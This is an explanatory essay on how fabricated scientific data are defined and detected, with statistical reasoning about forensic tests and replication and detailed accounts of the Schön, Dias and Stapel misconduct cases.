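# How fabricated scientific data is detected, and what this shows about catching a deceiver who knows what investigators expect

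## What fabrication is, and how it differs from error

Data fabrication is the reporting of measurements, answers or observations that nobody collected. Falsification is the altering, swapping or dropping of real data so that the record misstates what the study found. Official definitions of research misconduct usually list both alongside plagiarism, which concerns credit rather than data. Known cases come from physics, medicine, psychology and political science, and they range from a few altered numbers to long series of studies that never took place. The people responsible are insiders who know what their colleagues hope to find and what a believable result looks like. Increasingly, they also know which checks a suspicious reader will run. Investigators have still caught some of them, but there is much better evidence about how they did it than about whether the same methods would work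 against someone who had prepared for the inquiry.

### The official definitions

American universities use definitions from the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000), which applies to all federally funded research. It defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The office added the words "data or" after public comment, to make clear that a researcher can fabricate raw data (the individual measurements or answers) as well as results. Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, in a way that makes the research record misrepresent the research. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, kept both definitions almost word for word in its revised *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*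 (2024). The revised rules apply to allegations that an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026.

A false number in a paper is not by itself misconduct. Under the regulation as it stood in August 2026 on eCFR, the government's online text of federal rules, an institution must prove that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the allegation is more likely true than not. Destroying records after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct, and so is claiming to have the records but refusing to hand them over. Neither clause covers a researcher who says that the files were lost years ago. This gap matters because a lost hard drive is an obvious excuse for a fabricator, although HHS left institutions free to draw conclusions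 against the accused from other facts.

There is no federal definition of honest error. The 2000 policy excluded error and differences of opinion from misconduct, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy added that agencies need not disprove them. HHS later proposed defining honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", as quoted by the National Law Review, but dropped the proposal after most commenters on it called a definition unnecessary. Error is therefore defined only by the absence of intent, knowledge and recklessness. These concern the researcher's state of mind, which a table of results doesn't show directly.

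### One table, several histories

Suppose a psychologist reports that forty volunteers rated their willingness to give to charity on a scale from 1 to 7, half of them after reading about a generous neighbour and half after reading a neutral text. The paper gives this result:

| Text | People | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous neighbour | 20 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Neutral | 20 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of people. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, an SD of 1.2 means that about two-thirds of the first group gave ratings between 3.6 and 6.0. Numbers like these, which condense many answers into a few figures, are called summary statistics.

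Another twenty volunteers from the same population would give a slightly different mean by chance. This variation between samples is called sampling error, and its typical size for a mean is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people, here 1.2/√20, or about 0.27 points. Real data contain such variation automatically, but a fabricator has to remember to add it.

The gap between the two groups is 0.9 points. To judge whether luck could have produced it, researchers compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two texts had the same effect. The p-value for this table is about 0.03, and researchers in many fields by convention call anything below 0.05 statistically significant.

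This table could come from a sound experiment, a careless one or no experiment at all, and nothing in it favours one of these explanations over the others. Three people in the neutral group might have received a questionnaire with the scale reversed, so that each meant 6 but circled 2, and an assistant entered the 2s uncorrected. Correcting the error adds 12 points to the group's total, raises its mean from 3.9 to 4.5, and leaves a gap of 0.3 that chance easily explains. Alternatively, the author might have recruited no one and made up the four figures after checking earlier papers for typical means and SDs in this kind of study.

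Falsification produces the same table, but the study does take place, and the author then changes the answers to improve the result. *A new generation of poster children of fraud in behavioral science* (2023) quotes the memoir of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, on the first time he did this. Alone in his office, he changed "an unexpected 2 into a 4", then a 3 into a 5, and ran the analysis again. He felt entitled to do so because he had based his hopes for the result on a thorough reading of the literature.

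An investigator needs evidence from outside the table to tell the histories apart. The careless author can produce forty questionnaires, and anyone who reads the three odd ones will find the mistake. An author whose study was sound can produce sheets that match the data file, along with session dates and records of payments to volunteers. These establish the data's provenance, a traceable history of who collected the data, where, when and with what records. An author who invented the data must refuse to produce records, claim they were lost, or fabricate again in more detail, which means inventing forty ratings that are consistent with one another and creating a trail of payments in accounts kept by other people.

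### Anomalies, and what they prove

Published numbers sometimes contain an anomaly, a feature that honest data collection would rarely or never produce, such as a mean of 7.4 on a seven-point scale. Hartgerink and Wicherts (2016), in *Research practices and assessment of research misconduct*, use impossible means like this to separate a scientific question from a legal one. The scientific question is whether the result is valid, and a mean outside the scale is invalid because no responses on that scale could average to it. The legal question is who did what, and with what intent. The impossible mean doesn't show this, because a typing error could also produce it.

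Hartgerink and Wicherts give an example of a less clear-cut anomaly, a table from a retracted paper that Stapel co-authored. Of its 32 cells, each with a mean and an SD, 15 exactly repeat another cell. Hartgerink and Wicherts regard even one exact repeat as extremely rare in honest sampling, which seems too strong. All the means in the table fit groups of fifteen people with whole-number scores. With so few people and such low scores, only a limited number of mean-and-SD pairs can occur, so some repeats should turn up by chance. Fifteen repeats still looks like a lot, but judging how strongly they suggest fabrication requires calculating how many to expect by chance.

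Checks of this kind are forensic tests, which assess whether reported data could have arisen in the way the author says. An honest study that such a test flags is a false positive. (Statisticians also use this term for a chance result that looks like a real effect.) How likely a flagged study is to be fabricated depends on how often the test produces false positives and on the base rate, the share of examined studies that are fabricated. Where fabrication is rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest studies than fabricated ones.

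Ordinary mistakes are common enough to make fabrication harder to identify. Hartgerink and Wicherts cite surveys of the psychology literature in which 12.5 to 20 percent of articles contained at least one misreported statistic that turned a non-significant result into a significant one. Most of these are presumably slips, though authors may not have been eager to notice them. Discover's *Using Science to Sniff out Science That's Too Good to Be True* similarly warns that suspiciously neat data can suggest fraud without proving it. In the cases it describes, other hard evidence followed, and in most of them so did an admission.

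### Selective analysis

Many practices fall between error and falsification. Every number is real, but the report still misleads. Hartgerink and Wicherts describe a researcher who fails to find a predicted effect, looks at men and women separately, finds the effect only in women, and publishes it as though that had been the prediction. Searching this way raises the chance of a false positive. Someone who measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which truly differs between the groups, has a 23 percent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05.

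The Dutch committees that investigated Stapel found a lot of this as well as the invented data. In extracts reprinted in *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2015), they describe researchers who selectively merged experiments to reach significance and who, when results were not significant, removed outlying participants without telling the reader.

Whether this is misconduct depends on which part of the federal definition one reads. The Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that leaving out data counts as falsification when it misleads the reader about the results, and removing participants with inconvenient data without saying so seems to qualify. But a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, which is hard to show if half a field trims its data this way. Selectively reported data are also harder to detect than invented data, because they come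 from real people and carry real sampling error, so tests for invented numbers often won't flag them.

### An opponent who can change policy

Larger samples, control groups and repeated measurements protect against error because error does not react to them. A thermometer that reads two degrees high will still read two degrees high when someone checks it against another. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, contrasted two devils that differ in whether they react. The Augustinian devil is only the absence of order. It may take all our resources to uncover, but once uncovered it does not change its policy to confuse us further. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it at the first sign that we have begun to understand it.

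Wiener called nature an Augustinian devil, meaning an opponent that does not learn a physicist's methods. The physicist can take as long as he likes over an experiment, so his success depends on his best moments, whereas a chess player's depends on his worst. Wiener thought that this work inclines scientists to treat any opponent as honourable, which helps them in research but makes them easy to dupe in war and politics. A fabricator is a dishonest opponent inside the laboratory, where colleagues have even less reason to expect one.

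The cost to the evidence can be put in numbers, which are made up here for illustration. Let an honest experiment give the expected result 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false. The result is then 16 times as likely under a true hypothesis as under a false one, and this likelihood ratio measures how far the result should move a reader. A fabricator reports the expected result either way, so the ratio for a fabricated paper is 1 and the paper should move nobody. A reader who cannot tell which kind of author wrote the paper, and who gives fabrication a probability *f*, faces

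$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{0.8\,(1-f) + f}{0.05\,(1-f) + f}$$

With *f* at 2 percent, the ratio falls from 16 to about 12, and with *f* at 10 percent, it falls to under 6. A better experiment can raise the ratio only so far. Even if honest experiments never erred, the ratio would be 1/*f*, or 50 when *f* is 2 percent. No precision claimed in the paper could raise it further, because a fabricator can claim the same precision. Only evidence about *f* itself, such as that from forensic tests and outside records, can raise it above this limit.

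The formula assumes that fabricators write what the field expects. An essay for the American Physical Society by the Caltech physicist David Goodstein offers some support for this. He named three factors that he had nearly always found where fraud occurred: career pressure, a field in which nobody expects results to repeat exactly, and a scientist who thinks he knows how the experiment would come out if done properly. One Caltech postdoc submitted a paper with phony data and planned to substitute real data before it appeared. Goodstein drew on experience rather than a survey, and he warned that the three factors do not always lead to fraud. Still, if he is right about the motive, some invented findings will be true, and an honest repetition of the study will confirm them.

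Nobody can have invented data to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Older data that a new theory explains are therefore a little safer from this kind of fabrication than data collected afterwards to test it, even though successful predictions are usually preferred as evidence.

Many exposed fabricators were poor opponents by Wiener's standard. People are bad at imitating chance (after five heads in a row they expect tails), so Hartgerink and Wicherts argue that invented data will tend to depart from chance at some level. This applies to numbers made up by hand, but an informed fabricator, who knows which tests the data will face and prepares for them, can use a computer to generate random numbers. The known cases also include only fabricators who left something to find.

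The main cases are listed below by the year a public accusation, retraction or official finding first exposed them. Gino and Dias have denied fabricating data.

| Researcher | Field | Year | Evidence that first raised suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Hendrik Schön | Condensed-matter physics | 2002 | Identical noise in graphs of different experiments |
| Diederik Stapel | Social psychology | 2011 | Reports from young researchers around him |
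| Lawrence Sanna | Social psychology | 2012 | SDs too alike across groups |
| Dirk Smeesters | Consumer psychology | 2012 | Means too alike across groups |
| Yoshitaka Fujii | Anaesthesiology | 2012 | Results too uniform across groups, with first warnings in 2000 |
| Michael LaCour | Political science | 2015 | Survey response rates that other researchers could not match |
| Ranga Dias | Condensed-matter physics | 2022 | Irregularities in published magnetic measurements |
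| Francesca Gino | Behavioural science | 2023 | A published effect that a doctoral student found implausible |

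## Failed replication: the Schön and Dias cases

Many laboratories tried and failed to repeat the work of Jan Hendrik Schön and Ranga Dias, two physicists who claimed to have made new superconductors, but in neither case did the failures establish fraud. Investigators established it from duplicated curves, data files and the testimony of students. In Schön's case, physicists had by then spent about two years on fruitless experiments. The two cases are good tests of the common view that science corrects itself because other laboratories will repeat an experiment and fail to find an invented result.

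### Schön's claims at Bell Labs

After a doctorate at the University of Konstanz in Germany, Schön came to Bell Labs, the research laboratory of Lucent Technologies in New Jersey, in the late 1990s. He studied crystals of organic (carbon-based) molecules, which usually conduct badly. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), his method relied on a field-effect transistor, a thin crystal covered by an insulating layer, usually of aluminium oxide, with an electrode called the gate on top. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the crystal's surface, which lets current flow. A higher voltage draws more charge, until the insulator breaks down. With an exceptionally good insulator, one might hope to draw enough charge to turn an organic crystal into a metal or even a superconductor, which carries current with no resistance,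 normally only at very low temperatures. Schön reported that he had done this.

According to *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022), Schön spent a single night at the end of 1999 on his supposed discovery of the fractional quantum Hall effect, a subtle behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, in an organic crystal. He then claimed to have made organic-crystal lasers, superconducting plastic and single-molecule transistors. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days.

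Other physicists rushed to build on Schön's work but couldn't. Doug Natelson of Rice University, who tried to reproduce the superconducting plastic, told Garisto that "our devices just didn't act like their devices". Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002) put the number of groups working on Schön's results at about 100 and the cost of trying to reproduce them at tens of millions of dollars. The Institute of Physics gave much lower figures in *Lessons from Schon* (2009), at least a dozen laboratories and millions of dollars, though it seems to have counted only the pursuit of his superconductors and only American government money. People early in their careers were also harmed, since graduate students had based their doctoral research on the results and junior professors their bids for tenure.

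### How physicists explained the failures

Almost nobody took the failures as a sign of fraud, because there were good reasons to expect them. The experiments needed very pure crystals, which Schön's colleague Christian Kloc had been working on since 1997. They also needed an oxide layer that could withstand very high voltages, and Schön made his layers on one machine in his old laboratory in Konstanz. Arthur Ramirez, who was trying to reproduce the work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached electric fields of about 15 million volts per centimetre before his layers broke down, while physicists estimated that the superconductivity required up to 80 million. A better machine or a more practised operator could easily account for that gap. Ramirez once said that Schön had "magic hands". Robert Dynes, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, told Weiss of Science News that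 he had thought the group was keeping a secret.

Schön made failures to replicate his results easier to accept by admitting that his own attempts did not always work. When colleagues asked to look at a device under the microscope, he kept "forgetting" to bring one back from Germany until they stopped asking. Ball recounts this in *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns*, drawing on *Plastic Fantastic*, the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich's book on the case. Ball found it touching and disturbing that highly skilled researchers who could not reproduce the results assumed they were incompetent.

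They were being reasonable, since difficult experiments often do depend on skill that nobody has written down. Ramirez pointed out that the Bell Labs group had spent years assembling theirs. By July 2002 his own group had also had some success, using the same kind of transistor to make a crystal of carbon-60, a football-shaped molecule, conduct roughly like a metal. They hoped to make it superconduct. At this stage, a real result that was hard to reproduce would have looked much the same to him as one Schön had invented.

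The Stanford physicist Bob Laughlin objected to the quality of Schön's data in August 2000, and Ivan Schuller of San Diego doubted that the materials could survive the fields Schön claimed to apply. But Derbyshire (2009), who reviewed Reich's book, dates the first suspicion of fraud to early 2002. When Bell Labs managers heard of problems in the autumn of 2001, they attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

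### Identical noise

The physicists Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo found the decisive evidence by accident while preparing a patent application. They wanted to use one of Schön's papers to show how new their own technique was, and they noticed that he had duplicated data. In April 2002 researchers at Bell Labs contacted Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, about a strong resemblance between two of his papers, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. The papers described transistors made from different layers of molecules, yet their curves had the same noise at both ends, down to each wiggle. Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found the same noise at the high-voltage end of a curve in a third paper, about a transistor made from crystals of another molecule, pentacene. He and Sohn later found two more sets of matching curves, which brought the number of suspect papers to six.

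Matching noise is better evidence of copied data than matching curve shapes. Two similar transistors should give similar curves, because the same physics governs both. Noise is the part of each reading that comes from random disturbances, which differ from one measurement to the next even with the same device. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader can distinguish ten equally likely levels of noise at each point. Two independent measurements would then agree at any one point one time in ten, and at twelve points in a row one time in a trillion.

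Identical noise proves that at least one figure does not show what its caption says, but it does not prove intent, since an author can insert the wrong file. Schön said that he had mixed up the figures, and he published a corrected one in *Science*. A mix-up could reasonably explain one duplicate, but it was a weaker explanation for problems in six papers. It also does not fit the pentacene curve, which matched the other two only at its high-voltage end. Inserting the wrong file would have duplicated the whole curve, so the partial match suggests that someone joined pieces together.

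Reich concluded that individual scientists had corrected the record, rather than science correcting itself. She wrote that researchers in dozens of laboratories had tried to replicate the work and many others were sceptical, but only a couple of them became whistle-blowers, and it took the duplicated data to make them do so.

### What the Beasley committee found

In late May 2002 Bell Labs appointed five physicists and engineers, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford, to investigate. They received allegations about 25 papers and selected 24 allegations for detailed study. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) sorts these into three classes: substituted data, unrealistic precision, and results that contradict known physics. *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (Physics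 Today, 2002) gives an example of each.

The substitution example comes from the paper on polythiophene, the superconducting plastic. One of its figures plots resistance against temperature for different amounts of charge on the surface. The committee obtained the plotted numbers and found that one curve, divided by 3.96, matched another in the same figure at every point but one. Opening the wrong file by mistake would not explain the multiplication. Schön accepted that the polythiophene data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen, and the committee called this a clear, unambiguous case of misconduct.

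The precision example is a preprint in which Schön reported the fields at which his oxide layers broke down. His results followed a bell curve almost perfectly. If theory predicts that 100 layers will fail within some range, the actual number will typically be off by about 10, and only in a very large sample does this scatter become small relative to the count. The committee judged that this precision would have required 5,000 measurements. The data also counted against his other claims, because the curve was centred on 23 million volts per centimetre and very few of his layers could have reached the 80 million that the superconductivity seemed to need.

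The paper on superconductivity in a carbon-60 transistor contradicted known physics. The charge in such a transistor sits in an extremely thin surface layer, where the resistance should fall gradually as the material becomes superconducting, but in Schön's curve it fell abruptly. Above the transition, he had replaced measurements with points calculated from an equation. He told the committee that he "felt that a smoother curve would look much better".

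The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. It considered six others troubling but unproven, and the remaining two had no clear connection to publications. It cleared all of the coauthors of misconduct. None of them had witnessed any of the most significant measurements. Bell Labs fired Schön at once.

Most of the evidence that could have shown whether the experiments took place was gone. Schön had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. He had also damaged or discarded all his working devices, and the Konstanz machine no longer produced exceptional layers. The committee relied instead on processed numbers embedded in electronic drafts of the papers. These revealed more than the printed figures had. McEuen, who had found the duplicated curves, had not known about the equations and was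 shocked by "this other layer of stuff".

Schön said in his defence that he had made mistakes in presenting effects he had really seen. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) quotes his written response: "I am convinced that they are real." The committee had no data, devices or witnesses, and said it could neither confirm nor refute his results directly. Its findings of misconduct therefore did not depend on failed replications, and would have stood even if the plastic had turned out to superconduct.

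### Did he give colleagues what they expected?

Considerable evidence suggests that Schön fitted his data to what other scientists expected. Reich traced the habit back to Konstanz, where he smoothed data to bring his results into line with accepted values. At Bell Labs, when currents were disappointing, he moved a curve upwards. Sohn said the data in his later work were "too clean" and were what one would expect from theory rather than experiment. A 2009 Physics Today review of Reich's book describes his colleagues as guiding him, sometimes without realising it, through their ready acceptance and enthusiasm.

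Referees also helped Schön. The historian David Kaiser, in his review of the book for American Scientist (2009), explains that Schön learned from their reports exactly what would convince a sceptic. If a referee asked whether he had checked for some further sign of superconductivity, he could supply it in the next draft, in perfect agreement with theory. Peer review normally strengthens honest work, but here it showed a fabricator what to fabricate. Schön was in this respect an informed fabricator, prepared for a specialist who would ask whether his results made physical sense but not for someone who would lay one graph over another.

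Schön also got some of the physics wrong. His breakdown data followed a bell curve, but the committee had expected a different distribution. An insulating layer fails at its weakest spot, and the statistics of weakest spots usually produce a lopsided curve. The sharp transition in carbon-60 was a similar mistake. Both mistakes suggest that he knew roughly what his audience hoped to see but had not worked out how a real device would behave. This account of his methods relies heavily on Reich's reconstruction from interviews and correspondence, and Schön never accepted that he had invented the effects.

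Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, wondered why anyone would fake a spectacular result that others were bound to check. The only reason he could think of was that the author was a "true believer" who hoped for the credit when somebody else confirmed it. Schön's own statement, quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible*, is consistent with this. He said he believed that others would reproduce his results and offered to work hard at it himself, "since reproduction will be the only proof".

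### Ranga Dias and room-temperature superconductivity

Two decades later, a similar case arose in the same field. In October 2020 Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became superconducting at room temperature under very high pressure. In March 2023 his group claimed the same for lutetium hydride with added nitrogen, at about 21 °C and a far lower pressure of roughly 10,000 atmospheres.

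The first doubts about the 2020 paper concerned the physics. Dogan and Cohen (2020), in *Anomalous behavior in high-pressure carbonaceous sulfur hydride*, calculated that the resistance fell too sharply for the type of superconductor the compound would have to be. The Beasley committee had raised the same objection to Schön's carbon-60. But Dogan and Cohen looked for other physical mechanisms that might explain the data, and did not suggest that anyone had tampered with them.

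Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, concentrated on the magnetic data. A superconductor expels magnetic fields. To detect this, experimenters apply a small oscillating field and record the voltage in a coil near the sample, which changes when the sample becomes superconducting. In a high-pressure experiment, the sample is tiny and much of the voltage comes from the equipment around it, so they subtract this background. Hirsch asked for the unprocessed data in November 2020, and Dias and his coauthors refused, as Chemistry World reports. By October 2021, Hirsch had argued in *On the ac magnetic susceptibility of a room temperature superconductor* (Hirsch, 2021) that the magnetic data were probably fraudulent. Dias and his coauthors released the raw data that December, thirteen months after his request.

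Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva then compared the raw data with the published curves. They describe two problems in *Extended Comment on Nature 586, 373 (2020) by E. Snider et al* (2022). The published curves were much less noisy than the raw readings and the background. Subtraction should have the opposite effect. If the readings have random noise of typical size $\sigma_1$ and the background has independent noise of size $\sigma_2$, their difference has noise of size

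$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

which is larger than either. Even a perfectly smooth background would leave the noise in the readings as it was.

The other problem was in the curve for a pressure of 160 gigapascals, about 1.6 million atmospheres. Hirsch and van der Marel could split it into a smooth curve and a part that moved only in fixed steps. This pattern alone might be innocent, because a coarse digital meter gives readings in steps, and subtracting a smooth background from them would leave a similar pattern. The comparison with the raw data is harder to explain innocently. Hirsch said the team could not have produced the published results by the method in the paper or from the raw data. He had long criticised the theory that led physicists to look for superconductivity in such compounds, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone with the two sets of numbers could check his argument. *Nature*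 retracted the paper in 2022.

Researchers tried to replicate the lutetium claim much sooner than they had Schön's work, probably because many laboratories can reach 10,000 atmospheres and the experiment didn't require a special machine like the one in Konstanz. Before the end of March 2023, a group in Nanjing had made nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride and, in *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH$_{2\pm\text{x}}$N$_y$* (2023), reported no superconductivity at pressures below about 60,000 atmospheres, even at 10 degrees above absolute zero. Other attempts soon failed. *Anatomy of the band structure of the newest apparent near-ambient superconductor LuH$_{3-x}$N$_x$* (2023) lists several, including one in which researchers cooled a related compound without nitrogen to 1.5 degrees above absolute zero.

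A defender could still have objected that these laboratories had made the wrong material, and one of them plainly had. *No evidence of superconductivity in the compressed sample* (2023) describes a sample made from lutetium foil and a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen gas, which analysis showed had taken up no nitrogen. Its failure to superconduct is therefore weak evidence about a compound that contains nitrogen. The Nanjing result is better evidence because that group did get nitrogen into the material, though perhaps not in the same amount or arrangement. *Nature* retracted the lutetium paper on 7 November 2023, and Science News' *A controversial room-temperature superconductor result has now been retracted* counted this as Dias's third prominent retraction.

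The other retracted paper also raised the problem of duplicated figures. According to a copy of Dias's Wikipedia article on Shadowwiki, the physicist James Hamlin had discovered that Dias's doctoral thesis plagiarised his own, and was looking into this when he noticed that a figure in Dias's thesis resembled one in a later paper. Like Hsu and Loo, Hamlin found the match while looking for something else.

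Rochester's first three inquiries found no misconduct, according to a physicist's account on a University of Göttingen (2024) web page. In the fourth, the investigators also interviewed the students who had worked on the experiments, and the students could not connect the published data with their own measurements. Dias's graduate students had repeatedly raised concerns, Inside Higher Ed reports. As with Stapel, junior people close to the work knew things that a reader of the papers could not. The fourth inquiry ended in a 124-page report, which *Nature*'s journalists found in court documents. The investigators concluded that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and had deliberately misled his coauthors and journal editors, according to *Nature*'s *How a physicist faked his blockbuster superconductivity claims*. In November 2024 the university told Inside Higher Ed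 that Dias was no longer an employee, but did not say whether it had dismissed him. Dias has denied fabricating data.

### What a failed replication can show

A failed replication is evidence of fraud only to the extent that invented claims fail more often than honest ones, and honest claims fail often. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36 percent of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated experiments from the country's biomedical laboratories, reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 percent of 47 experiments had replicated, depending on the criterion. Small samples, selective analysis and missing details of method could account for most of these failures without any fraud. The replication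 rates may not carry over to condensed-matter physics, but they are far too low for a failed replication to justify an accusation of fraud.

An example with made-up numbers shows how little one failure should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 2 percent of published findings are fabricated and that 60 percent of honest findings are true. Let a replication have the same error rates as the honest experiment in the earlier example, so that it confirms 80 percent of true findings and 5 percent of false ones. The chance that an honest finding fails is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 50 percent. Suppose also that fabricators guess badly, so that only 10 percent of their findings are true. The chance that one of these fails is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 87.5 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a finding is fabricated, given that one replication has failed, is

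$$\frac{0.02\times 0.875}{0.02\times 0.875+0.98\times 0.5}\approx 0.034$$

One failure therefore raises the probability of fabrication from 2 percent to 3.4 percent. More failures make it nearly certain that the finding is false, but 40 percent of honest findings are also false, so no number of failures can raise the probability of fabrication above 4.4 percent.

Much depends on how well the fabricator guesses:

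| Share of invented findings that are true | Probability of fabrication after one failure | After an endless run of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

If fabricators are right as often as honest researchers, replication doesn't help identify them. If they are right more often, a failed replication is weak evidence that the author was honest. Fabricators could be right more often because an honest researcher has to report what the experiment gave, including flukes, whereas a fabricator who knows the field can report what the best theory predicts, and other laboratories may well confirm it.

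The same calculation gives a very different result for duplicated noise. Suppose one honest paper in a thousand contains a duplicated curve through a mix-up, and one fabricated paper in ten contains one through carelessness. Because honest papers so rarely contain a duplicate, finding one raises the probability of fabrication from 2 percent to about 67 percent. A second duplicate from the same author should count for less than the first, since an author who mixes up files once may well do it again.

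Replication is more informative when many separate findings by one author fail. With the numbers above, if fabricators guess badly and the failures are independent, ten different findings that each failed in many laboratories would raise the probability of fabrication to over 98 percent. Often the failures are not independent, because a faulty instrument or a contaminated batch of crystals could spoil all ten findings of an honest author. Much of Schön's work depended on one machine. His long list of unrepeatable results was a good reason to examine his data closely, but it could not replace that examination. Sohn recalled that frustration over the failures was nearing its peak when the duplicates came to light.

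A fabricator who understands this can easily defend against replication by claiming things that are probably true, or that few people have the means to repeat. Duplicated noise is just as easy to avoid by generating fresh random numbers for every figure. McEuen thought that Schön could have succeeded if he had been a little less blatant. If Schön had generated new noise each time, Hsu and Loo would have had no duplicate to notice, and physicists would still have had only the failed replications, which most of them had taken as a reason to try harder.

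## Reports from colleagues: the Stapel case

As with Schön, failed replications did little to expose Diederik Stapel. Colleagues who could not repeat his findings tended to blame themselves, according to a news report in Behind the Black's *An investigation has concluded that a fired Dutch researcher falsified data*. Three young researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands caught him in 2011 by using data files that he had given to his students and collaborators but that readers of his papers never saw.

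### How Stapel worked

Stapel took his doctorate in Amsterdam in 1997, became a professor at Groningen in 2000 and moved to Tilburg in 2006. He studied how small cues change what people think and do, for example whether litter makes white travellers sit farther away from a black stranger. *The Mind of a Con Man* (Bhattacharjee, 2013), a New York Times profile, describes how Stapel came to invent a whole dataset at Groningen. He had flashed pictures of attractive or unattractive faces at students and asked them to rate their own looks, expecting the attractive face to lower the ratings. The experiment did not give him the result he wanted, so he sat at his kitchen table and typed in ratings that did. He knew that only a small effect would be believable. His first attempt produced too large a gap, so he adjusted the numbers over several days until they looked right. The paper appeared in 2004.

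He later developed a routine that involved other people. Willem Levelt, who chaired Tilburg's investigation, described it in October 2011, and a translation is on Andrew Gelman's blog (2011). Stapel and one junior researcher would work out a theory and hypotheses together. They then prepared the experiment in detail, down to the questionnaires, pictures and rewards, and in many cases the junior researcher also drew up tables of the results they expected. Stapel loaded the materials into his car and drove off, supposedly to a school where he had contacts. Paid assistants there were supposed to run the study and enter the answers. Some weeks later he gave the junior researcher a data file to analyse and write up.

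The tables of expected results showed Stapel exactly what to fabricate. Schön had learned from referees' reports what would convince a sceptic, but only after submitting a paper, whereas Stapel could find out before he invented any numbers. The long preparation also made the research look real to the people doing it, because everything was real except the data collection, and nobody else was present for that.

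One study tested whether people eat more sweets from a mug with the word "kapitalisme" on it than from a mug with the same letters jumbled. A student bought the mugs and the M&M's and loaded them into Stapel's car. Stapel said he was going to a high school in Rotterdam, but he later told Bhattacharjee, "I was the only subject in these studies." He threw most of the questionnaires into a bin and filled one in at home while eating M&M's at what seemed a reasonable rate. He weighed the mug before and after, then built the rest of the dataset around the amount he had eaten.

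Stapel chose his hypotheses with the same care. He wanted each experiment to be "just this extra step that everybody was waiting for". Callaway reports in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* that he sometimes offered a colleague data he claimed to have collected earlier, which matched exactly what the colleague needed, and became a co-author in return.

He also had answers ready for anyone who wanted to see more. He said the schools would deal only with him and would not like junior researchers dropping in on their classes. He also said that neither he nor the schools had room to store the paper questionnaires. If a collaborator persisted, Stapel said that close cooperation required mutual trust, and he might hint that a doctoral position was not guaranteed.

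### Colleagues who suspected him

Ad Vingerhoets, another psychologist at Tilburg, came close to exposing Stapel by asking an ordinary question. They had designed a study in which children coloured in a cartoon character, either crying or with no expression, and then had the chance to share their sweets. Stapel said he would run it at a school. A few weeks later he showed Vingerhoets a sheet with means, standard deviations and a measure of the questionnaire's reliability. The results supported the hypothesis, and Vingerhoets was delighted. While writing the paper, he wondered whether boys and girls had differed and asked for the data. Stapel replied that nobody had entered them into a computer yet.

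That answer made little sense, because the figures on the sheet seemed to require a computer. Stapel had prepared the result his colleague was hoping for but not the breakdown by sex, which any real data file would have contained. Vingerhoets suspected fraud and consulted a retired professor, who asked whether he really believed that someone of Stapel's status had faked data. Vingerhoets decided not to report it. The Manitoban's *Breach of integrity* (2011) mentions three other researchers who had raised concerns earlier, but nobody followed them up.

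The investigation that succeeded began in the spring of 2010, when a graduate student noticed anomalies in three experiments that Stapel had run for him. The student asked for the raw data, but Stapel said he no longer had them. Later that year the student told a recently hired young professor about his worries. The professor started going to Stapel's laboratory meetings and then proposed a joint project, mainly to see how Stapel worked. They designed studies on whether reminders of the financial crisis make people more generous. In early February 2011 Stapel said the studies had worked well, but inconsistencies in the data convinced the professor of fraud. A senior colleague in the United States told the professor he did not need to feel obliged to report it.

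The student refused to drop the matter. A second graduate student went through datasets that Stapel had supplied to students and postdoctoral researchers over several years, and she found many anomalies. In the clearest one, two rows of data were nearly identical, as if Stapel had copied one participant's answers to invent another. Checking many files was better than asking Stapel about one, because an innocent mistake could explain an odd row in a single file but not similar problems in many.

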